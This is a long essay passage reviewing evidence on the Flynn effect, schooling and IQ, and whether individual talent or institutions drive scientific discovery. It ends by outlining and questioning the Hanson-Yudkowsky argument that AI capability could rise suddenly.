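The wheels in the experiments clearly improved over five generations, but it was less clear whether the people adjusting them understood more. The Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century, allows a similar comparison over a much longer period.

### Measuring the rise

A test publisher tries out each new IQ test on a sample of the public and sets the sample's average to 100. Scores on an up-to-date test therefore always average about 100, so detecting a rise requires comparing different times. One method is to give the same people an old test and a new one. If they average 106 on the old test and 100 on the new one, the public probably improved by about six points between the two tryouts. The other method is to give the same test to people of the same age in different decades, as some armies do with conscripts.

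Either method can mislead, because a new edition may contain easier or harder kinds of question, and researchers may recruit different sorts of people in different decades. In *To g or Not to g?*, Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026) used both methods on the same 1,187 twins from around Louisville, Kentucky, who took three successive editions of a standard children's test between 1957 and 1999. Average IQ rose by about three points per decade of birth. When the testers switched to a newer edition, scores usually dropped by three to seven points, depending on the children's age and the type of question. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is good evidence that the rise is not just a product of how psychologists measure it.

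The usual estimate for the twentieth century as a whole is also three points a decade. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at three to four points a decade for *fluid* intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and two for *crystallized* intelligence, the use of things already learned, such as vocabulary.

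The gains have since shrunk in several rich countries. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* (Hegelund, Teasdale and colleagues, 2021) covers nearly 1.6 million Danish men born between 1940 and 2000, whose army test kept the same questions throughout. On a scale where men born in 1940 average 100, those born in 1980 averaged 108.9. Scores rose 3.8 points across the birth years of the 1940s but only 0.3 across those of the 1970s, and then fell. The averages for men born from 1959 to 1986 are estimates because their records were incomplete, so the exact peak is uncertain. One point of the later fall, between men born in 1991 and those born in 1992, coincided with the test's move from paper to computer.

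The rise may also have slowed in the United States. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024), in *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, analysed results from 186 people aged 16 to 90 who took both the 2008 and 2024 editions of the main Wechsler test for adults. The gain was 1.2 points a decade, compared with 2.6 to 2.8 in a similar comparison of the previous two editions. It was the same in a second sample of 98 sixteen-year-olds. The samples are small, and people may do better on a second test because they have practised on the first. The exact rate matters in American courts because they may not sentence people with an intellectual disability to death, and professional guidelines for the diagnosis recommend subtracting 0.3 points from an IQ score for every year since the test's tryout.

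At three points a decade, IQ scores rise 30 points in a century. An average person from a hundred years ago would score about 70 on today's norms, roughly where psychologists begin to consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. Yet most people at that time ran households and learned trades without difficulty, so scores must have risen much faster than everyday competence.

### Brothers in Norway

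Natural selection is too slow to raise scores this quickly, but the mix of families in a country can change within a generation. Some researchers feared that scores were falling because lower-scoring parents were having more children. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) tested this with the army test scores of Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991, matched to family records.

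The comparison between brothers depends on full brothers inheriting their genes from the same two parents. There is no reason to expect a younger brother to inherit better genes than his older brother while national scores are rising, or worse genes while they are falling. If scores changed only because different families were having children, the trend would not appear between brothers.

Younger brothers usually score a little lower than older ones, so the researchers also had to separate the effect of birth order from the effect of time. Suppose, for illustration, that the younger of two brothers normally scores two points lower. If changing conditions in the country raise scores by one point between their births, the gap shrinks to one point, and if they lower scores by one point, it widens to three. This change should be bigger for brothers born further apart, while the effect of being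 second-born stays the same.

In *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019), Bratsberg describes two versions of the comparison between brothers. The first used all the brothers and adjusted for birth order and each family's average. It showed a rise until about 1975 and then a decline, though a much smaller one than between families.

The second version used families whose first two children were boys, and corrected for three problems. First, the brother of a very high scorer usually scores closer to the average, because he is unlikely to have been equally lucky. Second, the gap between first-born and second-born children can change over time, for instance if more younger children finish school. Third, more men were missing scores towards the end of the period, and these men tended to have low-scoring brothers, so the true decline was larger than the decline in the raw figures. After these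 corrections, the trend within families fully matched the trend between them.

The changes were small. The American magazine Reason reports that the average rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989. That is a little over two points a decade in each direction.

Something that changed over time must have affected brothers who grew up in the same homes. This is strong evidence against changing genes or a changing mix of families as the main cause, at least in Norway. It doesn't identify the cause, because "environment" includes everything from lessons to diet. The close match also depends on the corrections in the second version. The study included only men with two Norwegian-born parents, so immigration can't explain the result, but the study also can't show how immigration affected the national average.

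Comparing brothers also can't reveal a change in the test, because the younger brother takes the later version. Wahlkrantz and Melin (2026) report in *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* that the Norwegian army made its arithmetic questions multiple-choice in the 1990s. Men born in 1975 reached military age in the middle of that decade. Multiple choice should raise scores by making guessing easier, but the timing of the change is still a reason for caution about the turning point.

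American data are less clear. *It Runs in the Family* (Wänström, O'Keefe and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier analysis of the children of a national sample of women, which found most of the rise between families, not within them. The paper's own analysis of about 9,200 of these children found that those whose mothers had their first child later did better in mathematics and reading. But all the mothers were born between 1957 and 1964, so those who had their first child later were also older mothers, and women who wait longer tend to have more education. The tests also measured school achievement instead of IQ. These problems make the American evidence a weaker test of the genetic explanation than the Norwegian study.

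### What went up?

Which abilities changed may offer a clue to the cause. The Norwegian army's test covers arithmetic, words with similar meanings, and *matrices*, which are grids of shapes with one missing. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, examined each part separately. Total scores rose until 1993, mostly because people got better at matrices, and then fell because they got worse at words and arithmetic. The researchers concluded that neither trend came from a change in general ability.

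RiotIQ reports in a forum post about the study that arithmetic scores ended up lower than in 1957. According to the post, the researchers attribute the fall in vocabulary scores to outdated words and the fall in arithmetic scores to Norwegian schools moving away from hand calculation. Matrix scores held steady after the peak. The test may have been too easy to register further gains, which could partly explain this, since Helland-Riise, Norrøne and Andersson (2024) found in *Large-Scale Item-Level Analysis of the Figural Matrices Test* that it measures high scorers imprecisely.

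Scores from different years are comparable only if equally able people have the same chance of answering each question correctly whenever they take the test. Psychologists call this *measurement invariance*. A question about the word "scythe", for example, becomes harder as fewer people cut hay by hand, even if nobody's reasoning gets worse. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in which French scores seemed to fall between 1999 and 2009. A later analysis found that some questions had become harder for people of the same ability, which removed the evidence for a decline.

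In *The Demise of the Flynn Effect*, the pseudonymous blogger Cremieux goes further and argues that both the effect and its reversal tend to vanish once researchers correct for such problems. The Norwegian results give this view some support, but it can't be the whole explanation. Andrzejewski and colleagues found that scores on an Austrian test rose between 2011 and 2018 even though its questions worked the same way in both years.

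Even if the scores are comparable, the general factor, *g*, may not have risen. Oberleiter and colleagues compare it to all-round ability in the decathlon. Good hurdlers tend to be good at the long jump too, so an athlete's results in one event help predict the others. If athletes start to specialise, their total points may rise for a while even as the events become less closely related. Perhaps modern education and work have made people specialists in the same way. A group of researchers in Vienna looked for this in three sets of scores:

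| People tested | Years | Scores | Links between abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,267 people in German-speaking countries | 2005–2024 | Rose on all six parts | Clearly weaker |
| 1,392 residents of Austria | 2005–2018 | Rose on all six parts | Slightly weaker, possibly by chance |
| 204 Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers | 1992–2016 | Rose on most parts | No clear change |

In the first study, *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024), the share of differences in scores explained by a single general factor fell by four to seven percentage points. (The "positive manifold" is the tendency that *g* summarizes.) In the second, by Andrzejewski and colleagues, that share fell only from 90.8% to 89.2%. The pilots and controllers had passed a demanding selection process, so their results may not apply to most people. The case for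 growing specialisation therefore rests mainly on one study.

Weaker links between tests would not show that average *g* had stayed the same. If every pupil in a class gained ten points on every test, the average would rise but the links would not change. Researchers therefore have to study averages and links separately.

Giangrande and colleagues tried to measure the change in the average directly. They first assumed that only *g* had risen, so each of the 11 parts of the children's test should improve in proportion to how closely it is tied to *g*. Under that assumption, *g* rose by about 3.1 points a decade. But eight of the parts did not fit the pattern. Putting pictures in order to tell a story and quickly copying symbols improved more than expected, while vocabulary and general knowledge improved less. The largest mismatches were about three points a decade.

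The model with a single general factor also fitted the children's scores badly. It scored about 0.62 on a common index where a good fit is above 0.95. Some of the gain seems common to many abilities, but the data can't establish how much of it counts as a gain in *g*.

Some psychologists call gains that don't follow *g* "hollow". Giangrande and colleagues reply that the harm alcohol does to a child before birth doesn't follow *g* either, and nobody considers that harm unimportant. This is a good reason to take the gains seriously, though it doesn't show that people became better at everything.

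A wider survey, *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, pools more than 3,000 comparisons from 1909 to 2025, covering over two million people. It also found that the change varied by narrow ability, from a loss of about one IQ point a decade to a gain of three.

### What schooling does to scores

School is an obvious candidate for the cause, because children spent far more time there as the century went on. But abler children also tend to stay in school longer, so comparing people with more and less schooling exaggerates its effect. The psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob dealt with this problem in a 2018 meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. According to *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease*, they combined 142 estimates from 42 sets of data on more than 600,000 people. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows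 attenuated effect* gives the average result for each type of comparison:

| Who was compared | Stage of education | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|---|
| Children of nearly the same age, born either side of the date that decides when they start school | First years of school | 5.23 |
| Pupils who had to stay in school for different lengths of time because the law changed | Later basic schooling | 2.06 |
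| People with similar earlier scores who went on to different amounts of education | Higher education | 1.20 |

The first two comparisons are the most convincing, because birthdays and changes in the law have little to do with a child's ability. In the third, people chose how long to study, and matching them on an earlier test doesn't fully correct for that, because any one score depends partly on luck. Of two teenagers who both score 110, the one who goes to university is more likely to have had a bad day on that test, and so to score higher on the next one even without university.

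Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, in different places at different times. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a study of more than 100,000 men affected by the reform, one of the largest studies of a change in the law. It found that an extra year of schooling raised their army test scores at about age 19 by 3.7 points on average.

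These figures give a rough estimate of how much of the Flynn effect schooling could explain. Hegelund and colleagues report that Danish men born in 1980 typically had 11 years of education, two more than those born in 1940. At 2.06 points a year, two extra years would add about four points, and at Norway's 3.7 they would add about seven. Scores rose by nearly nine points in total, so longer schooling could account for a large part of the rise. These estimates are probably too high, though, because some of the extra Danish years came after basic schooling, when the effect is probably smaller.

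The Louisville results show that longer schooling can't be the only cause. The gain of three points a decade was already present at about age seven, when children have had little schooling. It did not clearly grow between seven and fifteen, though such growth is hard to detect because the test compares children only with others of the same age. The early gain points to a cause that already acts before school, such as better health or more educated parents.

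What schooling improves is also uncertain. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that school teaches facts and skills directly, but may also teach test-taking strategies and give pupils more practice in remembering and reasoning than most jobs would. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) found gains in memory and reasoning as well as knowledge among 6,567 children aged nine to eleven. Two years of schooling made more difference than inequalities in family background or measured genes had made since birth.

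But gains on several kinds of test need not come from a single general ability, known as *g*. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* followed about 1,100 people from age 11 to age 70. Those with more education had improved in particular skills, and the improvement did not seem to come through *g*.

Ivan Kroupin and colleagues published a more basic challenge in 2025. They studied tests of *executive function*, the ability to keep instructions in mind, switch between rules and hold back a first response. Psychologists usually treat it as a universal part of the mind. The researchers compared British children with children from rural communities on the border of Namibia and Angola who had little or no schooling, and found very large differences in performance on the standard tasks. They concluded that these tasks partly measure abilities that develop in societies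 with schools. The groups also differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of schooling, but it does suggest that following arbitrary rules about shapes on a card is a learned skill.

### How a small push becomes a large rise

Studies of twins usually find that IQ is highly heritable in adults, meaning that genetic differences go with much of the variation between people in the same society. This seems to leave the environment too little power to raise scores by 30 points. Suppose genes account for 75% of the variation. Environments account for the other 25%, and since the spread of IQ scores has a standard deviation of 15 points, the part due to environment has one of:

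15 × √0.25 = 7.5 points

A rise of 30 points would then require the average environment to improve by four standard deviations. The average environment today would have to be better than that of all but about one person in 30,000 a century ago, which is hard to believe.

In 2001 the economist William Dickens and James Flynn proposed a solution based on feedback between people's abilities and their environments. A girl who finds reading slightly easier than her classmates reads more, joins a harder class and makes friends who talk about books, which all improve her reading further. A small genetic advantage can therefore become a large difference in ability, and much of that growth happens through her surroundings.

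Identical twins who grow up apart share the same small genetic advantage, so both tend to find their way to similar surroundings, including similar books and classes. Their scores end up close together, and twin studies attribute all of that similarity to genes, even the part that came from the books and classes. The environment can therefore affect scores much more than the 25% not attributed to genes suggests.

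The same feedback can amplify a change that affects a whole society. Suppose better schools raise everyone's scores by three points, and each point gained brings back another 0.7 through a better environment. The first three points bring 2.1 more, which bring 1.47 more, and so on:

3 + 2.1 + 1.47 + 1.03 + … = 3 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 10 points

The total gain depends heavily on the strength of the feedback. It would be six points if each point gained produced another 0.5, and 30 if each produced another 0.9.

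A society-wide change also lasts longer than most individual luck. An inspiring teacher may help a child for a year, but the advantage tends to fade afterward. When everyone improves, each person also gains from having more capable classmates and colleagues. In Dickens and Flynn's example, television made basketball popular, more people played it, and each player had to improve to keep up.

The model shows that high heritability and a large environmental effect can both be true. There is less evidence that it describes what actually happened. Wänström and colleagues report that one meta-analysis placed it among the two best-supported theories of the Flynn effect, but that researchers still disagree on the causes. The 0.7 in the example is invented, and because the true strength of the feedback is unknown, the model can fit a rise of almost any size. It also needs something to start the process.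 Hegelund and colleagues consider better education, better nutrition and less infectious disease the most important contributors to the rise.

### Better minds or better test skills?

The evidence suggests that rising IQ scores reflect both real gains in ability and better test-taking, in proportions that nobody has been able to measure. An extra year of compulsory school raised scores by several points on an army test taken years later, which would be unlikely if the whole rise came from test-taking tricks. But Norwegian men became worse at arithmetic than their grandfathers while doing much better at matrix puzzles, which should not have happened if the whole rise were in general ability.

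To solve a matrix problem, a person has to ignore what the shapes look like and find the rule that connects them. Modern people practise this habit of thought constantly, in algebra lessons and when using spreadsheets and computer menus. Someone who is better at it can solve more problems of that kind without help, so individual cognition has improved in that respect. The habit resembles the tools for thinking, such as Hindu-Arabic numerals, that Henrich and Muthukrishna describe. Whether people who score higher also invent more is a separate question.

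Part of the gain may have come from physically healthier brains. The average height of Danish men rose from 175 centimetres for those born in 1940 to 180 centimetres for those born in 1980, which suggests better childhood nutrition. Average height and average IQ rose together across birth years, with a correlation of 0.97. But any two things that rise steadily over the same decades will be strongly correlated, and among individual men the correlation was only 0.26. The spread of Danish scores also narrowed as the average rose, which would be expected if the people held back most by poor food, illness or little schooling had gained most.

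Better food and medicine usually reach children through farms, clinics and public health services, so even healthier brains can depend a good deal on institutions. The resulting part of the Flynn effect is therefore hard to attribute to either brains or culture. Those who emphasize brains can fairly point out that people must already have had the capacity to benefit, since good food and schooling have never enabled a chimpanzee to learn algebra.

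Learned gains also aren't inherited genetically, as an evolved increase in brain size would be. If schools caused the fall in Norwegian arithmetic scores, a few decades of less practice in hand calculation undid all the improvement since 1957.

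## Do able individuals or good institutions drive discovery?

The rise in test scores during the twentieth century would have sped up invention only if discovery depends heavily on individual ability. Different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which is one reason to doubt that it does. Isaac Newton developed calculus in the 1660s, and Gottfried Leibniz developed it independently in the 1670s. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray disclosed their telephones on the same day, according to the business-school magazine INSEAD Knowledge. Without Bell, people would probably have had the telephone at about the same time, because the knowledge it required was already circulating.

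### How often do two people find the same thing?

William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 such coincidences in 1922, and the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025) reports that the sociologist Robert Merton found 261 in 1961. But these lists can't show how common the coincidences are, because their compilers left out discoveries that only one person made. Historians also search much harder for Newton's rivals than for the rivals of someone who wrote a minor paper.

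A better method is to take a whole field and count. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, gathers several attempts:

| What researchers counted | Share with more than one discoverer |
|---|---|
| Research projects in a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics | About 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| US patent applications that led to a formal dispute over who invented first, 1998–2014 | At most 0.02% |

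The survey figure is rough. Of the scientists surveyed, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to their current project, and Clancy doubles this, assuming they were halfway through. The patent figure leaves out anyone who learned of a rival and gave up before applying.

These rates also indicate roughly how long the world would wait for a discovery if its discoverer had done something else. If there is a 3% chance each year that another person makes it, the chance that nobody does for 20 years is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. If the yearly chance is 10%, that chance falls to about 12%.

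Important discoveries are probably more likely to be made more than once, because more people are looking for them. Papers on proteins that more than one team had worked out independently received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Clancy concludes that someone else would usually have come up with a major idea, but not with most of the details. The ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance nobody can see in advance. For 20 years the mathematician Persi Diaconis asked every American who might know how to solve a certain problem, without success. When the Cold War ended, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on problems of that kind.

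A discovery made independently by two people may still have required unusual ability. Leibniz, who developed calculus independently of Newton, was far from average. Merton himself thought his lists of multiple discoveries left a role for genius. He counted 32 that involved the physicist Lord Kelvin, and found that it took some 30 other scientists, several of them famous, to match Kelvin's contributions. On this view, it would take many very good scientists to replace one genius.

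### Do abler people discover more?

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, has followed several thousand Americans who did exceptionally well on a university entrance test before age 13. The psychologists David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow, its longtime leaders, compared people within the top 1% for mathematical ability. Those in the top quarter of this group were later more likely than those in the bottom quarter to publish scientific papers and hold patents. The difference remained among people with the same level of degree. This counts against the popular idea that extra ability stops mattering once a person is clever enough.

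High scores also brought these children opportunities, including fast-paced summer courses and places at leading universities, so ability may not explain the whole difference. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (2017), by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, addresses part of this problem by linking the test scores of Finnish conscripts to patent and income records. Men with higher scores were more likely to become inventors, even compared with brothers close in age, who grew up in the same home. Parents' income mattered too, but much less after the researchers allowed for the parents' education and the son's score.

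The Finnish conscripts took the test as young adults, so their scores already reflected their schooling. The Norwegian school reform showed that schooling can raise such scores by several points. Brothers can also differ in their teachers, friends and interests. Still, the brother comparison makes it hard to argue that test scores predict invention only because clever children come from comfortable families.

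### When a leading scientist dies

Another way to find out how much one able person matters is to see what happens when that person dies suddenly. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died unexpectedly at an average age of 57. They compared the scientists' co-authors with similar researchers whose eminent co-authors were still alive.

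After a scientist died, their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The loss was greater for co-authors who worked on similar topics, but no greater when the scientist had been well connected to the main funding agency. This suggests that the co-authors had relied more on the scientist's ideas than on their influence.

The effect on a whole field is different. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, a later study by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, compared the small research fields of 452 star scientists who died with similar fields whose stars lived on. After a death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the field, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers beforehand, so the outsiders' gain offset their loss. The total rose by about 5%, though the estimate is too imprecise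 to rule out no change.

The newcomers mostly came from other fields, drew on different earlier research and wrote a disproportionate number of highly cited papers. The researchers found little sign that living stars had kept them out by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. A star can therefore help close colleagues while holding back other people.

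Neither study measures what the star would have discovered. The second leaves out the star's own papers, so losing them doesn't count as a decline. The people who replaced a star may also have been exceptionally able. The results therefore show that a field can manage without a particular leader, but not that it can manage without talent. Since these were American biomedical researchers, the balance between individuals and institutions could be different in mathematics, where people work in very small teams.

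### Growing up near inventors

Talent does not lead to invention in people who never think of becoming inventors. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019) linked patents to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. They found that children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes, and that early test scores explained relatively little of this gap.

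The researchers also found that children who grew up around inventors were more likely to invent. These children tended to patent in the same narrow technology as the adults around them, and girls were more likely to do so when the local inventors in that technology were women. A general talent for inventing, inherited from their parents, would not easily explain such specific patterns. Bell and colleagues estimated that the gap in invention between men and women would halve if girls met as many female inventors as boys meet male ones.

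That estimate assumes that exposure would work as well for girls who currently lack it as it did for those who had it. Families also choose where to live, and parents who want a daughter to become a chemist may move near other chemists. Bell and colleagues conclude that America has many "lost Einsteins", people who would have produced important inventions if they had met inventors as children. This conclusion supports both sides of the argument, because it suggests that some children have unusual potential and that exposure to inventors helps them realize it.

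### When immigrants stop arriving

In 1924 the United States sharply restricted immigration from eastern and southern Europe. The law exempted professors and students, but many of them stayed away. Moser, Parsa and San (2025), in *Immigration and Innovation*, traced the careers of 82,094 American scientists and estimated that the country lost 1,164 scientists from these regions over the next three decades. They then compared patents in other fields with patents in those where eastern and southern Europeans had been prominent.

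After 1924, American scientists produced 30% fewer patents in the fields affected by immigration restrictions than expected from a comparison with other fields. Scientists born in America accounted for most of the loss. The missing immigrants' patents would have made up only about 6% of it, and Americans already working in these fields became less productive. Nothing similar happened in Canada, which had no such restrictions, so these fields were probably not just going out of fashion.

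The size of the effect is harder to believe than its direction. Moser and colleagues attribute 21,674 missing patents to the absence of 568 physical scientists. That is about 38 patents per scientist, although each would have been expected to produce only two or three personally. One possible reason is that some Americans moved to other fields. The country would have lost nothing from these moves, but the comparison would count each one twice, as a loss in the field they left and a gain in the field they entered.

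The law also kept out factory workers. Doran and Yoon (2020), in *Immigration and Invention*, found that inventors applied for fewer patents in cities and industries that received fewer low-skilled immigrants. This could explain part of the fall if those industries used the affected fields of science. It is less likely to explain why output declined among American scientists who had worked with eastern or southern European colleagues.

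The opposite happened when Jewish scientists fled Nazi Germany for the United States. Parker (2014) reports in *Jews who fled Nazis revolutionized US science, Stanford economist says* that American patents rose by 31% in the fields where many of the refugees worked. The refugees attracted new researchers, who trained others. They were very able, but they also brought knowledge that few Americans had, so we can't separate the effect of talent from the effect of contact with new ideas in either episode.

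### Railways and surnames

If contact matters in itself, places where people can easily meet strangers should produce more inventions. Akcigit, Grigsby and Nicholas (2017), in *The Rise of American Ingenuity*, matched American patents to census records from 1880 to 1940 and found more invention in places with denser populations and better connections to other places. Railways would have provided many of those connections, but railway companies also preferred to build towards places that were already growing. A more convincing test would use towns that got a station only because they lay between two large cities.

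Posch, Schulz and Henrich (2024), in *How Social Structure Drives Innovation*, got around a similar problem with immigration by measuring how varied the surnames were in each American county. A county scores high if it has many equally common surnames rather than a few dominant ones. People with the same surname tended to have similar jobs and ancestry and to live near one another, so variety in surnames is a rough sign of how often different kinds of people met.

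Immigrants can make a county's surnames more or less varied. A hundred immigrants named Corleone add variety to a county that has no Corleones, but reduce it in one where half the people already have that name. The researchers used this fact, together with the timing of immigration from different places, to isolate changes in variety that had little to do with how inventive a county already was. Between 1900 and 1940, an increase of one standard deviation in variety raised patents per resident by 139% of their average. In 1940, one standard deviation was the difference in variety between Manhattan and a Pennsylvania county with two small cities.

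Variety did not increase in places that had already been inventive, and the result held after the researchers allowed for the number of immigrants and for the traits of particular surnames. But the kinds of immigrants who added variety may still have brought useful skills, which would increase patents even if they never spoke to their neighbours. The final version, *How Cultural Diversity Drives Innovation* (2026), reports that variety also helped individual inventors, which makes contact a more plausible explanation.

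A county can more than double its patents partly by attracting inventors from elsewhere, but a whole country can't grow by moving its own people around. National estimates are therefore much smaller. Terry, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Immigration, Innovation, and Growth*, calculate that increased immigration since 1965 may have raised American innovation and wages by 5%. Arkolakis, Lee and Peters (2026), in *Immigration, Innovation, and the Geography of Growth*, estimate that immigration after 1880 raised income per person by 8.2% by 1940. Both figures depend on the assumptions of the economic models used.

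### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer applied a similar idea to the last million years. Suppose everyone has the same small chance of thinking of something useful, and everyone can then use it. Twice as many people will have twice as many ideas, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the population, *P*. For most of history, better technology meant more food, and populations grew until people were no better fed than before. Population therefore grew along with technology:

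growth rate of population = *k* × *P*

Here *k* is a constant. If a population of 10 million grows by 0.05% a year, one of 20 million grows by 0.1%. The first doubling takes 1,000 years, the second 500 and the third 250. Kremer found that the world's population grew faster as it got larger, until about the 1960s, when richer people were having fewer children.

Kremer's claim is stronger than Henrich's. In Henrich's model of skill, each doubling of the number of learners adds a fixed amount to progress, whereas in Kremer's it doubles the rate of progress. But Henrich models a single skill that people may lose, while Kremer counts all inventions and assumes that nobody forgets them.

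Kremer also compared lands that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age. Larger lands began with more people, so they should have had better technology and denser populations by the time Europeans reconnected them around 1500. He estimated the density at about 4.9 people per square kilometre in Europe, Asia and Africa together, 0.4 in the Americas and 0.03 in Australia. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out.

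Tasmania fits the pattern less well, since the 4,000 people in Henrich's account would give it about 0.06 people per square kilometre, twice Kremer's figure for Australia. Five places are too few to separate the effect of population from the effects of climate, crops and animals suitable for farming. The long history also has a weakness, because nobody counted ancient populations and scholars infer their size partly from the technology people had.

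### How a result becomes something to build on

China had at least as many people as Europe, so population size alone can't explain why modern science took off in Europe. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), the economic historian Joel Mokyr gives much of the credit to the Republic of Letters, a network of European scholars who wrote to each other, published their results and argued about them. A scholar who published a discovery could earn a good reputation, which could bring a post at a university or court. Scholars who angered one ruler could often move to another's territory.

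The study of air pressure shows how these rules worked. In 1644 the Italian Evangelista Torricelli described an experiment with a glass tube of mercury, closed at the top and standing in a bowl of mercury. The mercury in the tube stayed about 76 centimetres high, and he proposed that the weight of the air on the mercury in the bowl was holding it up. The French friar Marin Mersenne, who corresponded with scholars all over Europe, spread the news. In 1648 Blaise Pascal had his brother-in-law carry a tube up a mountain, where there is less air above. The mercury stood several centimetres lower at the summit.

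Meanwhile, Otto von Guericke had built a pump in Germany that could remove air from a container. Robert Boyle read about it in a book, and Robert Hooke built him a better one in England. Boyle published his experiments in 1660, in enough detail for others to challenge them. A Jesuit, Francis Line, objected that an invisible thread, not the air, was holding up the mercury. To answer him, Boyle trapped some air in a bent tube, squeezed it with mercury and measured the result. This led to Boyle's law, which says that halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure.

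Denis Papin, who had worked with Boyle, described in 1690 how condensing steam under a piston would let air pressure push the piston down. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built a working engine on the same principle, though historians disagree about how much he knew of Papin's design.

Publication let Boyle start from Guericke's pump instead of inventing his own, and Line's mistaken criticism led to a better result than Boyle's first. Credit for being first gave people a reason to publish, but before such credit was secure, secrecy was often safer. Newton showed his calculus to only a few people and published no full account until 1704. Leibniz published his in 1684, and mathematicians on the Continent quickly began to extend it. For those 20 years, Leibniz's calculus did more for mathematics than Newton's, even though Newton had discovered his first, because other people could build on Leibniz's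 work.

Mokyr's account is better at explaining how knowledge accumulated than why industry grew where it did. The economist Robert Allen emphasises that high wages and cheap coal made steam engines worth building in Britain, even though Boyle's work was available across Europe. Institutions that don't involve scholars can also be useful. Posch and colleagues cite evidence that patenting fell when Prohibition closed American saloons, and that apprentices who travelled between masters spread skills across pre-industrial Europe.

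### Do groups have an intelligence of their own?

If institutions make people more productive by organising how they work together, some small groups should be consistently better than others with equally able members. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues tested this with 699 people in groups of two to five. The groups solved puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgments and divided up limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, and a single factor accounted for about 43% of the differences in the first experiment. The researchers called this factor *collective intelligence*, by analogy with the general factor in individuals. It was only weakly related to the members' average or highest individual intelligence. Groups did better when members were good at reading emotions from faces and shared conversation more equally.

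Later researchers disputed both parts of the finding. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the early data in 2017 and argued that the data did not support a single factor well. That year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three experiments in which the members' own IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups.

A 2021 meta-analysis by Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It again found a general factor, and the way members worked together predicted a group's score better than their individual skill did. But the researchers included several of the idea's original supporters, and good teamwork is hard to separate from good performance because a group that is succeeding tends to look well organised. Some groups probably are better than others at a range of tasks, and teamwork probably contributes. The stronger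 claim, that a group's intelligence has little to do with its members', is doubtful. These groups also worked together for a few hours at most, whereas getting from Torricelli's tube to an engine took decades.

### Substitutes or multipliers?

Extra ability should matter less where institutions are good if institutions can substitute for ability, and more if the two multiply. The Finnish conscripts provide some evidence that they multiply. A higher test score raised a man's chance of becoming an inventor by more if his father had a high income, presumably because he had more opportunity to use his ability. In American counties in 1940, the link between schooling and patents also seemed stronger where surnames were more varied. This is only a correlation in a single year, but we would expect it if educated people gain from meeting others who know different things.

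Institutions can substitute for some family advantages. In another Finnish study, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues found that having highly educated parents made a child much more likely to become an inventor, and that a 1970s school reform greatly reduced this advantage. The reformed schools seem to have given other children some of what educated parents had been giving theirs.

Institutions can also make any one genius easier to replace without making ability less important. Suppose ten trained people work separately on a problem, and each has a 20% chance of solving it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Removing one of them lowers it only to 87%. If all ten were less able and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 65%. If all ten kept their original ability but only three had been trained, it would be 49%.

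## Does the rise of humans suggest that AI could pull ahead suddenly?

Studies of discovery compare people who all have much the same kind of brain, so they can't show what a very different mind would achieve. The nearest thing to evidence for that is the split between humans and chimpanzees. Some forecasters conclude from it that AI could go from unimpressive to overwhelmingly capable with little warning.

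The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known version of this argument in 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson. The posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their nickname for a very sudden takeoff.

### From bigger brains to bigger machines

The argument runs as follows:

1. Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzees' brains and similar in design.
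2. Humans nevertheless became enormously more powerful than chimpanzees.
3. So a modest change to a mind can produce a vast gain in capability.
4. An AI is also a kind of mind, so a modest change to an AI might do the same.

The claim about size is secure, and Schoenemann cites more than 150 fossil specimens that support it. But the third statement follows only if the change in brains produced most of humans' power, and the fourth follows only if AI development can repeat whatever happened in humans.

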